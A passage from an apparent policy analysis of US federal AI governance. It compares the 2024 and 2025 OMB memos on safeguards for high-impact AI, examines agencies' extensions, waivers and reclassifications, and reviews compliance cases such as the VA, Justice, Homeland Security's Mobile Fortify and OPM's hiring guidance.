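Some of those 93 were presumably missing something else. According to the Council's page, agencies most often asked for more time to conduct independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. Mitigating emerging risks is a continuing task, so it is harder to mark as finished than a document. Timing probably explains some of the rest. Agencies had to apply for extensions in October, but the completion figures describe December, so an agency might have finished its assessment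 in between.

### What OMB considered

When deciding on a request, OMB considered why the agency could not comply by 1 December, what the agency was doing to comply and to limit the risks in the meantime, and whether a refusal would interrupt "critical government processes" by forcing the AI offline. Young's memo had told agencies to address the first two in their requests, but had not listed the possible interruption.

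It is sensible to consider the harm that switching a service off could cause. Langevin describes a programme at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), REACH VET, that uses a predictive model to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Turning off a model like that because a review is unfinished could do more harm than leaving it on for a few months. But the criterion also favours agencies that deploy first, because an agency whose staff already rely on a tool can argue that losing it would interrupt a service, while one still testing the same tool can't make that argument.

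The VA had 145 of the 227 riskier uses, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Only 21 uses across the government had no extension, so at least 124 of the VA's had one. The 91% figure therefore reflects the VA, a large hospital and benefits system, more than the average agency.

### The later count

In mid-December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 37 agencies and 1,757 AI uses. By 23 January 2025, the updated version, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), covered 41 agencies and 2,133 uses, of which 351 were rights- or safety-impacting.

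The growth came entirely from the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration, which were missing from the first version. Justice reported 124 rights- or safety-impacting uses, which account for the whole rise from 227 to 351. The updated page doesn't give a new total for extensions. If none of Justice's uses had an extension, the government-wide share with extensions would fall to 59%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 94%.

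The Justice Department's entries do little to narrow that range. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked entries for the same AI uses across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. They found that in 2024 the department left blank every required answer about whether a use involved personal information. It also left the impact assessment question blank for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching people's records that it had classed as rights-impacting.

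### Did the deadline fail?

The case that the deadline failed rests on the stop-use rule. Young threatened to end non-compliant uses, but OMB excused nine in ten of those on record when the date came. That decision set aside the safety requirement for any of these tools that were in use on 2 December without a required safeguard. The Council's page doesn't report how many requests OMB refused or how many tools agencies switched off, so it offers no evidence that the threat ended any use.

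Agencies still did a good deal of work in a short time. In late 2022, almost half of the agencies with known AI uses had not published even a basic list of them. Two years later, 37 agencies had filed inventories by about the due date, and most of the riskier uses had an impact assessment and an independent evaluation. The deadline's exact effect can't be determined, because the 2023 inventory did not record which uses were risky and some assessments may have predated the memo. But the memo specified in detail what an assessment had to contain, so agencies would probably have had to redo or extend much of their earlier work. A rule with no extensions might have led to less of this work, by pushing agencies to seek waivers or classify their tools as low-risk.

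The public record also improved, though unevenly. Das and colleagues counted 62 fields in the 2024 file, up from 10 the year before. An outsider could look up a tool and see whether its agency had asked for more time, which the 2020 order had never made possible. But many answers were thin. Agencies reported complete documentation of things like performance and intended use for only 17% of all entries, limited documentation for 32% and none for 16%.

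The evidence supports the second reading for the paperwork and the first for the threat to switch tools off. A fair verdict also depends on whether agencies with extensions finished the work during the extra year, which is hard to trace. Das and colleagues matched 272 of the rights- or safety-impacting uses to entries in the 2025 inventory. In 44 of these cases, the agency had moved the use out of the new high-impact category, so it no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. OMB never had to decide whether to enforce its ban on renewals, because Vought's memo replaced Young's in April 2025, about eight months before the longest extensions would have run out.

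## The 2025 US memo that put adoption first and kept the safeguards

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Vought's memo followed on 3 April, along with a second memo on buying AI. Vought gave adoption priority in tone and schedule, but he kept Young's central rule that an agency must put safeguards around its riskier AI or stop using it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the two memos as a break with the Biden administration's "risk-averse approach", which overstates how much Vought's memo changed. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

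### The adoption clauses

Vought told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". Larger agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish an AI strategy that listed their most important current and planned uses, assessed how ready they were to use AI well, and explained how they would remove barriers. Agencies had until late December to revise their internal rules on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy. These deadlines are firm but apply only to documents, so an agency could meet them without adopting any AI.

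Vought also reversed the order of Young's deadlines, making the strategies due six months before the safeguards.

Vought also moved decisions down the hierarchy. Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use, and a footnote encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the use's "mission outcome". In the hypothetical benefits office, this would probably be the manager responsible for shortening the queue. Choosing that manager makes sense because they understand the work and will have to answer for a tool that fails. But they also gain the most if the tool goes live, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, someone in this position may neglect safety work that earns no reward.

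### Seven safeguards and a year to apply them

The memo requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, an agency must test the tool and complete an impact assessment. It must also monitor the tool, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer human review and appeals, and let users and the public submit feedback.

The impact assessment is the most demanding of the seven safeguards. It has to cover the tool's purpose, data and likely effects, its costs and savings, a schedule for reassessment, and an independent reviewer's comments. The official who accepts the risk then signs the assessment, which makes it easier to establish later who decided to go ahead. Young had not required this signature.

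The "independent" reviewer works "within the agency", must not have helped develop the tool, and can only point out concerns and gaps. The official accepting the risk must receive those comments but may sign despite them. Young's reviewers in 2024 were also internal, although Langevin describes the use of internal reviewers as a change from that year. Young gave the task to the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or an office that already did testing, while Vought allows any colleague from outside the development team to do it.

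Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place and document them. For tools already in use, this deadline was four months later than the longest extensions OMB had granted in 2024, and agencies did not have to request it. Agencies got less relief for new tools, because they still have to complete the impact assessment before deploying them.

An agency must discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply, but the memo sets no deadline for doing so and no penalty for failing to. OMB can check compliance through "periodic accountability reviews" or by asking for records. Early doubts about enforcement centred on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. Quinn Anex-Ries told the trade outlet MeriTalk that DOGE's reported use of AI might already break many of the memo's rules. *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by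 AI* (Frazier, 2025) cited a Reuters report that DOGE had built tools to search staff communications in at least one agency for criticism of the President.

### Who can set a safeguard aside

An agency's Chief AI Officer can exempt a small, temporary pilot from all seven safeguards by certifying it and recording the certification centrally. The agency must still apply the safeguards where it can and, when possible, give people who may interact with the AI enough notice to make an informed choice about taking part. The officer does not have to write a risk assessment or report the pilot to OMB. Young's 2024 memo had no general exemption for trials in real-world conditions.

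The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more safeguards for a particular tool. The waiver requires a risk assessment, and the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. Frazier describes waivers as lasting a year and being renewable, but strictly they have no end date.

An "appropriate agency official", who need not be the Chief AI Officer, can decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, but must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The memo does not define "appropriate", so this could be the manager who wants to use the tool. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time and must give OMB the paperwork on request. However, a table at the end of the memo lists these decisions among the things agencies must report directly to OMB, so the memo is inconsistent about how much agencies must tell OMB without being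 asked. In either case, the agency normally has to publish a summary with its reasons.

The officer who champions AI therefore also decides when to waive its safeguards, as was already true under Young. The 2025 memo mainly changed the emphasis. The White House said the officers would now be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", although they would still mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI.

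Agencies can choose to add a second check. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared IT, also sends waiver requests to a board, according to Langevin, but its Chief AI Officer co-chairs that board. Langevin also found that some Chief AI Officers have technical expertise and their own staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated duties.

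The Department of Homeland Security has since moved toward looser safeguards. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One of these bans covers improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the officer could waive this ban without an independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

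Homeland Security's waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer formally still has to satisfy Vought's test before dropping one of the seven safeguards. The test does not cover rules the department made for itself, such as the surveillance ban. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the consistency requirement would limit waivers much, because a competent officer could write a justification that explained away any conflict.

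### Is the waiver test more permissive?

Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called Vought's waiver test "broader, more permissive" than Young's. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reported that Vought had kept the earlier process, and it is right about the wording.

| | Young, 2024 | Vought, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First ground: meeting the requirement | "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" | "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" |
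| Second ground: meeting the requirement | "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" |
| Basis | Risk assessment of the particular system and context | The same |
| Who decides | Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate | The same |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Yearly confirmation | By the agency | By the Chief AI Officer |

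Langevin paraphrased the second ground for a waiver as an impediment to "agency objectives", a phrase that appears in neither waiver clause. That would be easier to show than an impediment to "critical agency operations". Brookings made a smaller mistake when it described public disclosure of waivers as new, since Young had already required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

Langevin is right about the wider point that agencies now have more discretion, but this comes from other clauses. The most important one covers who can decide that a use presumed risky is not risky. Under Young's memo, only the Chief AI Officer could decide this, and the officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo, another official can decide, and the decision stands if the Chief AI Officer does nothing.

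Vought also narrowed the presumption. Young had presumed a listed use to be risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Vought's list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, which is already the main part of the definition of high-impact AI. An official who thinks a tool is not a principal basis might therefore conclude that the presumption never applied and that no notification or publication is required. This reading is doubtful, because the notification rule would then almost never apply. Vought also recognises in a footnote that AI can operate in a high-impact category without meeting the definition, and those are the cases where a written explanation would be most useful.

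Vought also removed election systems and a wide range of education tools from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. Brookings notes that he also removed the copying of a person's likeness without consent. Some of these uses can still be high-impact, since the general definition includes effects on access to education. But an agency no longer has to explain in writing why a particular education tool is not high-impact.

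The main differences between the two memos are as follows.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant uses | Stop after 1 December 2024 | Discontinue after 3 April 2026 | Kept, with a later date |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer | Kept |
| Risk review during use | At least yearly | Periodic | Narrowed |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities, reduce them and monitor | Describe data on protected groups, plan against unlawful discrimination and monitor for breaches of civil rights law | Narrowed |
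| Deciding that a presumed use is exempt | Chief AI Officer, with a risk assessment | Agency official, with written notice | Narrowed |
| Human review and appeals | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI | Widened |
| Opt-outs | Where practicable | In pilots only, when possible | Dropped for ordinary use |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None | Dropped |
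| Pilot exemption | None for real-world trials | Limited trials | Added |
| Cost analysis and signed acceptance of risk | Not required | Required | Added |

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, by Sorelle Friedler and Andrew Selbst, still finds the continuity with the 2024 memo more striking than the changes. It identifies the two biggest changes as a more explicit focus on managing risk and a lower priority for bias and equity. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, so she knows in detail what Vought cut, but she may also have a reason to emphasise how much of her work survived.

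### A benefits tool under the memo

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency first considers its claim-ranking tool in the summer of 2025. At six points, the agency could lawfully avoid some or all of the safeguards, or comply with them in ways that give claimants little protection.

1. The agency chooses how to build the tool. Vought's definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. If staff write a points table, with so many points for a terminal illness and so many for a complete medical file, none of the seven safeguards applies. A model trained on past claims is covered, however simple it is, although both could push the same people to the back.

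2. The Chief AI Officer certifies a six-month pilot in one office. Claimants never operate the tool, so the agency might decide that only its staff "interact with" it and need a chance to opt out. Opting out would not fully protect a claimant anyway, since anyone the model moves forward would still overtake those it did not score. When the six months end, the agency could argue that another six are still a limited duration.

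3. An official decides that the tool is not high-impact. The list of presumed uses includes the "adjudication of" requests for critical benefits, and the official could argue that sorting a queue is not adjudication. It is not enough that a person decides every claim, because the memo allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight. A better argument is that the final decision rests on medical evidence and not on the score, although the score almost entirely determines who waits. The government's personnel office has since taken a narrow view of the category for tools that support the evaluation of job applicants, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

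4. The manager accepts the risk despite a critical review. Suppose the reviewer finds that the model gives low scores to people with thin medical records, including some who could not afford a doctor. The manager can read this, plan a modest correction and sign. Young had told agencies not to use a tool whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. Vought did not repeat that test, though agencies must still stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible".

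5. The agency decides that an appeal against the ranking is not appropriate. Agencies can adapt an existing appeals process to cover AI, but a process built for refusals may be of little use to someone who has only waited longer. The claimant may not know that a model was involved, since the agency no longer has to notify people when AI contributes to a decision that harms them.

6. On 3 April 2026, with the assessment half finished, the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. The test is whether *meeting the requirement* would impede critical operations. Finishing an assessment would not hold up any claims, but switching off the ranking might. The officer could reply that on that day the two amount to the same thing, because the agency can comply only by switching the tool off. A request to OMB for six more weeks would suit the problem better, but Vought removed extensions. The agency now has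 to stop the tool for those weeks or rely on a waiver with no end date.

The agency would normally have to publish a summary of a waiver or of the decision that the tool was not high-impact, but the memo does not require it to publish the reviewer's comments or its reasons for refusing appeals.

### The case for the memo

One argument for the memo is that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. Vought asked agencies to set "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use, and the seven safeguards do not apply to low-risk tools such as meeting schedulers. The 2024 policy also exempted low-risk tools, but agencies had to check each tool against two definitions and apply nine or fifteen safeguards. Anex-Ries had doubts about enforcement but thought a single category would be "significantly easier" to apply because agencies only have to make one determination, according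 to *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

OMB also had reason to ask for less after the 2024 deadline, since the large number of extensions suggests that eight months was too short for that many safeguards. With the same illustrative 85% chance of finishing each safeguard on time, an agency has a 32% chance of finishing all seven, compared with 9% for fifteen. This comparison overstates how much easier compliance became, because Vought combined some tasks. For example, the independent review was a separate safeguard and is now part of the impact assessment.

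Combining tasks can still save work. An agency can refer to an existing privacy assessment instead of writing a new one and streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If the benefits office ranked claims for three programmes in much the same way, it might not need three separate approvals. Young had already allowed part of this saving by letting Chief AI Officers grant waivers and exemptions for groups of nearly identical tools.

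Barbaccia's claim that bureaucracy was the main cause of slow adoption has less support. His statement gave no figures, and several of the causes Brookings identified have little to do with safeguards. Frazier also warned that rushing deployment and overusing waivers would damage public trust and so could set back later attempts to adopt AI.

The pilot exemption has a stronger justification. The benefits office can test a ranking model on old claims, but it cannot learn how staff will respond to the scores or how waiting times will change until it uses the model on new claims. A small trial provides this evidence before the agency writes the impact assessment, which should make the assessment more accurate. But the exemption does not require the agency to record what it learned or to finish an assessment when the trial ends.

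## What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with Vought's memo, six months before they needed safeguards for their high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. It could find neither a plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. Two of the nine, NASA and the Justice Department, mentioned the government shutdown when asked.

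### Plans for finding risky uses

The Department of Labor (2025) would not authorise a high-impact use of AI unless both the office that wanted the tool and the Chief AI Officer signed its impact assessment and risk rating. The signatures had to follow a review by policy offices that included civil rights and privacy staff. If the Chief AI Officer's own staff had helped to build the tool, an outside auditor would check compliance. This partly addresses the dual mandate problem, because the office promoting AI would otherwise be inspecting its own work. Labor did not expect to need any waivers.

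In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised that any division unable to comply by 3 April 2026 would stop using the high-impact AI tool in question until it could. Before then, the acting Chief AI Officer would work with the officials in charge of each high-impact use to waive safeguards, pause the tool or halt it altogether. But the department gave itself until 30 September, the end of the 2026 fiscal year, to write its waiver procedure, so it could have kept to that schedule and still had no procedure at the April deadline.

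The Department of Transportation had more elaborate oversight arrangements. Its *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) says the department "fully embraces" the memo's pro-innovation approach. According to FedScoop, a committee on safety, rights and security advised the department's Chief AI Officer, and staff had to use a central database that tracked high-impact decisions, waivers and plans for reducing risk. Even so, Transportation was one of five departments that had not posted an updated inventory after the deadline.

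Most agencies described how they would grant a waiver, but none said it had approved one. *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (National Law Review, 2025) reported that the National Archives would allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that the VA's Chief AI Officer could suspend or end any AI use that lacked the minimum safeguards. The Securities and Exchange Commission only planned to develop a waiver process.

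### The 2025 inventory

The shutdown also delayed the inventories. OMB moved their publication date from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 and released a combined file in April. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from that file, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. They had presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided that they were not. Only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses were fully deployed. Another 1,479 were in development or procurement, 440 were pilots, 314 had been retired, and the remaining 338 were not in any of these four stages.

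Estimates of growth differ because OMB published two totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, measured from the early count of 1,757. The increase is 69% when measured from the later, more complete count of 2,133. Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use, because more than a quarter of the increase came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425. NASA told FedScoop that its increase came mostly from listing research projects it had previously left out, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

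Three agencies accounted for 86% of high-impact uses, with 215 at the VA, 114 at Justice and 55 at Homeland Security. The health department had two high-impact uses among its 447 entries.

For each safeguard, about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries in the combined file have no answer, and only 16 entries report an established way to appeal. These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because OMB requires answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Even among deployed uses, though, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some required information.

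The combined file reflects the months before the deadline better than the deadline itself, because it seems to predate the VA's April update. It shows completed pre-deployment testing for only 45 uses across the government, while the VA alone reported in April on its safeguards for twice that many.

### Results on 3 April

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared some of their replies with their inventories. The VA reported doing the most. It had filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. In December 2024 the VA had held at least 124 of the government's 206 extensions, so by its own account it had made a lot of progress in 16 months.

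The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but it did not say how many. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from text. The previous inventory had not given risk levels, so outsiders could not tell which risky tools, if any, the department had stopped using.

A NASA spokesperson said that the agency had removed uses that did not meet the requirements and that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But according to NASA's inventory, posted a week before FedScoop's article, the agency was still developing the monitoring for that use and had not completed the independent review.

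The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge, apparently its only deployed high-impact uses, as "not high-impact". The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. It also had one deployed high-impact use that still lacked some safeguards. The memo required agencies to discontinue such tools, but the EPA did not say it had done so. It said it was "coordinating across internal offices" to confirm the status of its AI.

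The results below are as they stood in FedScoop's April survey.

| Outcome | Agencies and uses | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | VA, 90 uses; Labor, one | Based on the agencies' own answers |
| Stopped | VA, four; State, one; Labor and NASA, number not given | State's was a pilot, which may have been exempt |
| Reclassified | Energy, two; Environmental Protection Agency, one | Some or all of the new labels may be correct |
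| Waived | Energy, one safeguard for one tool | Energy did not class the tool as high-impact |
| Unfinished | Environmental Protection Agency, one; NASA, one; State, two | State's entries lacked information about appeals |
| Silent | Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Homeland Security posted an update in July |

Several other agencies had little or nothing to report. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

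The stop-use rule had more visible effects at this deadline than in 2024, when OMB's published figures did not show that it had ended any AI use. The VA's four uses are the best evidence because they were deployed until around the deadline. But the VA may have had other reasons to drop a tool, such as poor performance or cost.

### The five silent departments

Silence mattered most at the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which together had 169 high-impact uses. Commerce and Transportation had at most one each, according to AI Analytics' counts. The health department had two, one of which was a planned system for checking the identity of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied migrant children. FedScoop reported that this system was not yet in use, so the department's promise to stop non-compliant tools applied to at most one deployed tool.

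On 26 August 2026, Transportation issued a department-wide AI policy with directives that its component agencies must follow throughout the life of an AI system (Department of Transportation, 2026), but such a policy does not record which safeguards a particular tool had in April. It is less clear what Health and Commerce did. FedScoop reported in August that some of the late departments had since posted inventories, but did not name them.

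FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had missed the April deadline and still had no updated inventory in August. In January, the FBI had listed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed any of the required safeguards for them. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* found similar gaps in other parts of the department, which said it was working on all the requirements.

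Katie Noyes, the FBI's Chief AI Officer, said in August that it had 139 approved AI uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory. She described a review board that tests each use in several environments and sends some "back to the drawing board". The FBI may therefore have done much of the safety work without publishing it. A spokesperson said the newly approved uses would appear in the next yearly inventory.

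OMB told agencies to update their inventories "as appropriate" to reflect compliance with the April deadline, but set no date for doing so. A department could therefore argue that it had met the safety requirement on time and would report it later. If its tools still lacked safeguards on 3 April, however, the memo required it to stop using them, regardless of what its inventory showed.

Homeland Security posted its update in July. It was in a partial government shutdown at the deadline, which might explain the late update but would not justify continuing to use a non-compliant tool. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses by July. It had also changed the status of several tools, which affected what it had to report.

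Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, changed the status of its licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot. The tool had been operational since September 2025, and ICE had previously listed every safeguard as "in-progress". ICE deleted those answers and gave no reason for the change. Staff can keep using a tool in pilot status, unlike the tools the VA returned to pre-deployment, and the pilot exemption can excuse the missing safeguards. FedScoop's report does not mention an end date for the pilot.

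Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department, downgraded an identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The agency had already reported on the tool's safeguards but erased those answers and published no justification. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set".

The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeal process was not applicable. ICE retired its Hurricane Score, a model it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The Department of Homeland Security gave no public reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the model had not helped ICE as intended. If she is right, ICE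 may have retired the model because of poor results rather than the deadline.

### Mobile Fortify

The Department of Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people in the street, is the best-documented case of a tool used long before its safeguards were ready. An ICE officer photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection, whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. The department's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app as a faster way to identify people than searching several separate databases.

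ICE began using the tool on 20 May 2025, almost seven weeks after Vought signed his memo. ICE had not finished the impact assessment that a new high-impact tool needed before deployment.

In November a coalition of advocacy groups complained in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. That assessment is separate from the AI impact assessment. In their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats objected that ICE had sent the app into the field while it was still an unfinished beta version.

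The public first saw the state of the safeguards on 28 January 2026, when the department posted its inventory. ICE classed the app as both deployed and high-impact. After eight months of use, it reported that every safeguard was still in progress:

- testing before deployment
- the impact assessment and independent review
- monitoring and operator training
- a fail-safe
- an appeal process
- feedback from users

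ICE wrote under potential impacts that it would identify them during the assessment, so it was using the app on people before it had worked out how the app might harm them.

ICE partly explained the missing tests by saying that it does not own the matching models and "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. It referred readers to a separate entry by Customs and Border Protection, which runs the models. It makes sense for the owner of a model to test its accuracy, but ICE's officers take the photographs and act on the results, so ICE would still have to train those officers and decide what they should do about a doubtful match. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), both agencies classed the app as high-impact, and it still needed several safeguards.

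By February, federal agents across the country were using the app, which drew on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). They used Homeland Security's images while detaining American protesters and people they suspected of being in the country illegally.

The deadline passed without any public record that ICE had finished the safeguards or withdrawn the app. FedScoop's April survey still described the app as in use. In June, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* on a Homeland Security document with plans to issue the technology to local police. At the time, the department's published inventory still showed every ICE safeguard as unfinished.

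The July update may have filled that gap, but FedScoop's account of it does not mention Mobile Fortify. Deployment took priority over the safety requirement at least from May 2025 to January 2026, because ICE used the app throughout and later reported that no safeguard was complete. The evidence is weaker for the weeks after 3 April, when the app was in use but ICE could have completed the safeguards without saying so.

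### Why agencies hardly used waivers

With extensions abolished, agencies that needed more time might have turned to waivers, but FedScoop described only one in April. Energy's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review for the document-search tool at Los Alamos. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the memo did not require that review.

Agencies have not explained why they used so few waivers, but waivers are more trouble than the alternatives. The Chief AI Officer has to decide personally and answer to OMB for the decision, and the agency had to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April. A waiver also removes only the safeguards it names, whereas another official can reclassify the tool and remove all seven.

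The waiver test is also poorly suited to work that is late, as in the benefits office example, and most of the unfinished work was tests, assessments and procedures that agencies had not completed in time.

Some agencies had no waiver procedure either. Besides Health and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still writing its waiver policy, according to Langevin.

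Doing nothing was even easier. The Justice Department went more than four months past the deadline without updating its inventory, and FedScoop's reports mention no action by OMB against it. An official who signs a waiver creates a public record of a missing safeguard, with a name attached, while one who leaves the inventory alone avoids this and so far seems to have faced no consequences. Quinn Anex-Ries thought waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach, and would then be a useful sign of how well the safeguards were working.

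### What the inventories cannot show

Most of the safeguard questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it has completed an impact assessment without publishing any of it. According to Langevin, Labor's assessments do not appear to be public. The VA's 90 sets of answers show that officials considered each safeguard, but not how good the testing was. AI Analytics records blank fields as "not stated" rather than "no", because an agency may have done the work without reporting it.

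OMB's form has a field for the date a tool became operational, but none for the dates the agency finished testing it and assessing its impact. When Homeland Security filled in its fields in July, readers could not tell whether it had completed the safeguards in March, as the memo required, or in the week before it posted the file. Adding fields for those two dates would take little work and remove most of this uncertainty.

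The inventories also omit some uses or list them late. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as pre-deployment, a category that required no answers about safeguards. Agencies withheld details of 24 uses from the combined file, and Brookings notes that the inventories do not cover AI deployed through DOGE. OMB forbids agencies to withhold a use merely to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily check agencies' reasons for withholding one.

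Even a complete entry describes only one tool. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* points out that a match can affect later decisions about travel and admission to the country, but no entry describes how the data moves from the officer's phone to the systems used for those decisions. A person wrongly matched in the street might therefore need to correct records in several places, and an appeal process for the app alone might not cover them all.

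## Deciding that an AI use is not high-impact, and relying on human review

An agency can reclassify a tool as not high-impact just by arguing in writing that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave other agencies such an argument for hiring tools. The argument depends on an official reviewing the AI's work independently and well.

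### The hiring memo

In OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo of 27 August, director Scott Kupor told agencies that they may be "compromising efficiency and quality" in hiring by failing to adopt AI. This adoption mandate supports the administration's goal of cutting the average time to hire someone to 80 days. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post that accompanied the memo, put the current average at 87 days. In the post, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

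Starr blamed the incentives of human resources employees, who risk being accused of misusing AI if they try it, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other parts of the agency. In terms of the earlier model of divided effort, he thought the reward for adoption was too low. Delays also do harm, since applicants take other jobs and managers go without staff. This is a good argument for clear guidance, but Starr did not estimate how many of the 87 days were due to the AI safeguards.

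Kupor listed four uses he considered generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing past hiring. An appendix sets conditions for each and also covers AI that scores candidates.

| Use of AI | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | An official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
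| Drafting qualification requirements and interview questions | Officials validate them against the job's actual duties | Nobody does or documents this before use |
| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | An official decides from the whole application and would reach the same result without the AI | Officials approve the output without checking the record |
| Recommending whom to reject or refer | The official records an independent conclusion that cites evidence | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
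| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | The official cannot review how the AI reached the score |
| Checking files before a job offer | The AI flags missing paperwork for staff to verify | The output influences a candidate's rating or eligibility |

The conditions for scoring look the most permissive. They can apply when AI is the only scorer, and the official may review "in summary form" how it derived a score. The wording also allows the AI to supply the scoring plan if an official certifies it.

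A tool that leaves the high-impact category must still follow existing hiring law. Agencies must check that AI-assisted rankings apply veterans' preference correctly, that disabled applicants can use the system, and that applicants can still ask for reconsideration if an agency finds them ineligible. Kupor also expected agencies to check samples to establish that résumé screening is accurate. These duties overlap with some of Vought's safeguards, but they do not replace the AI impact assessment.

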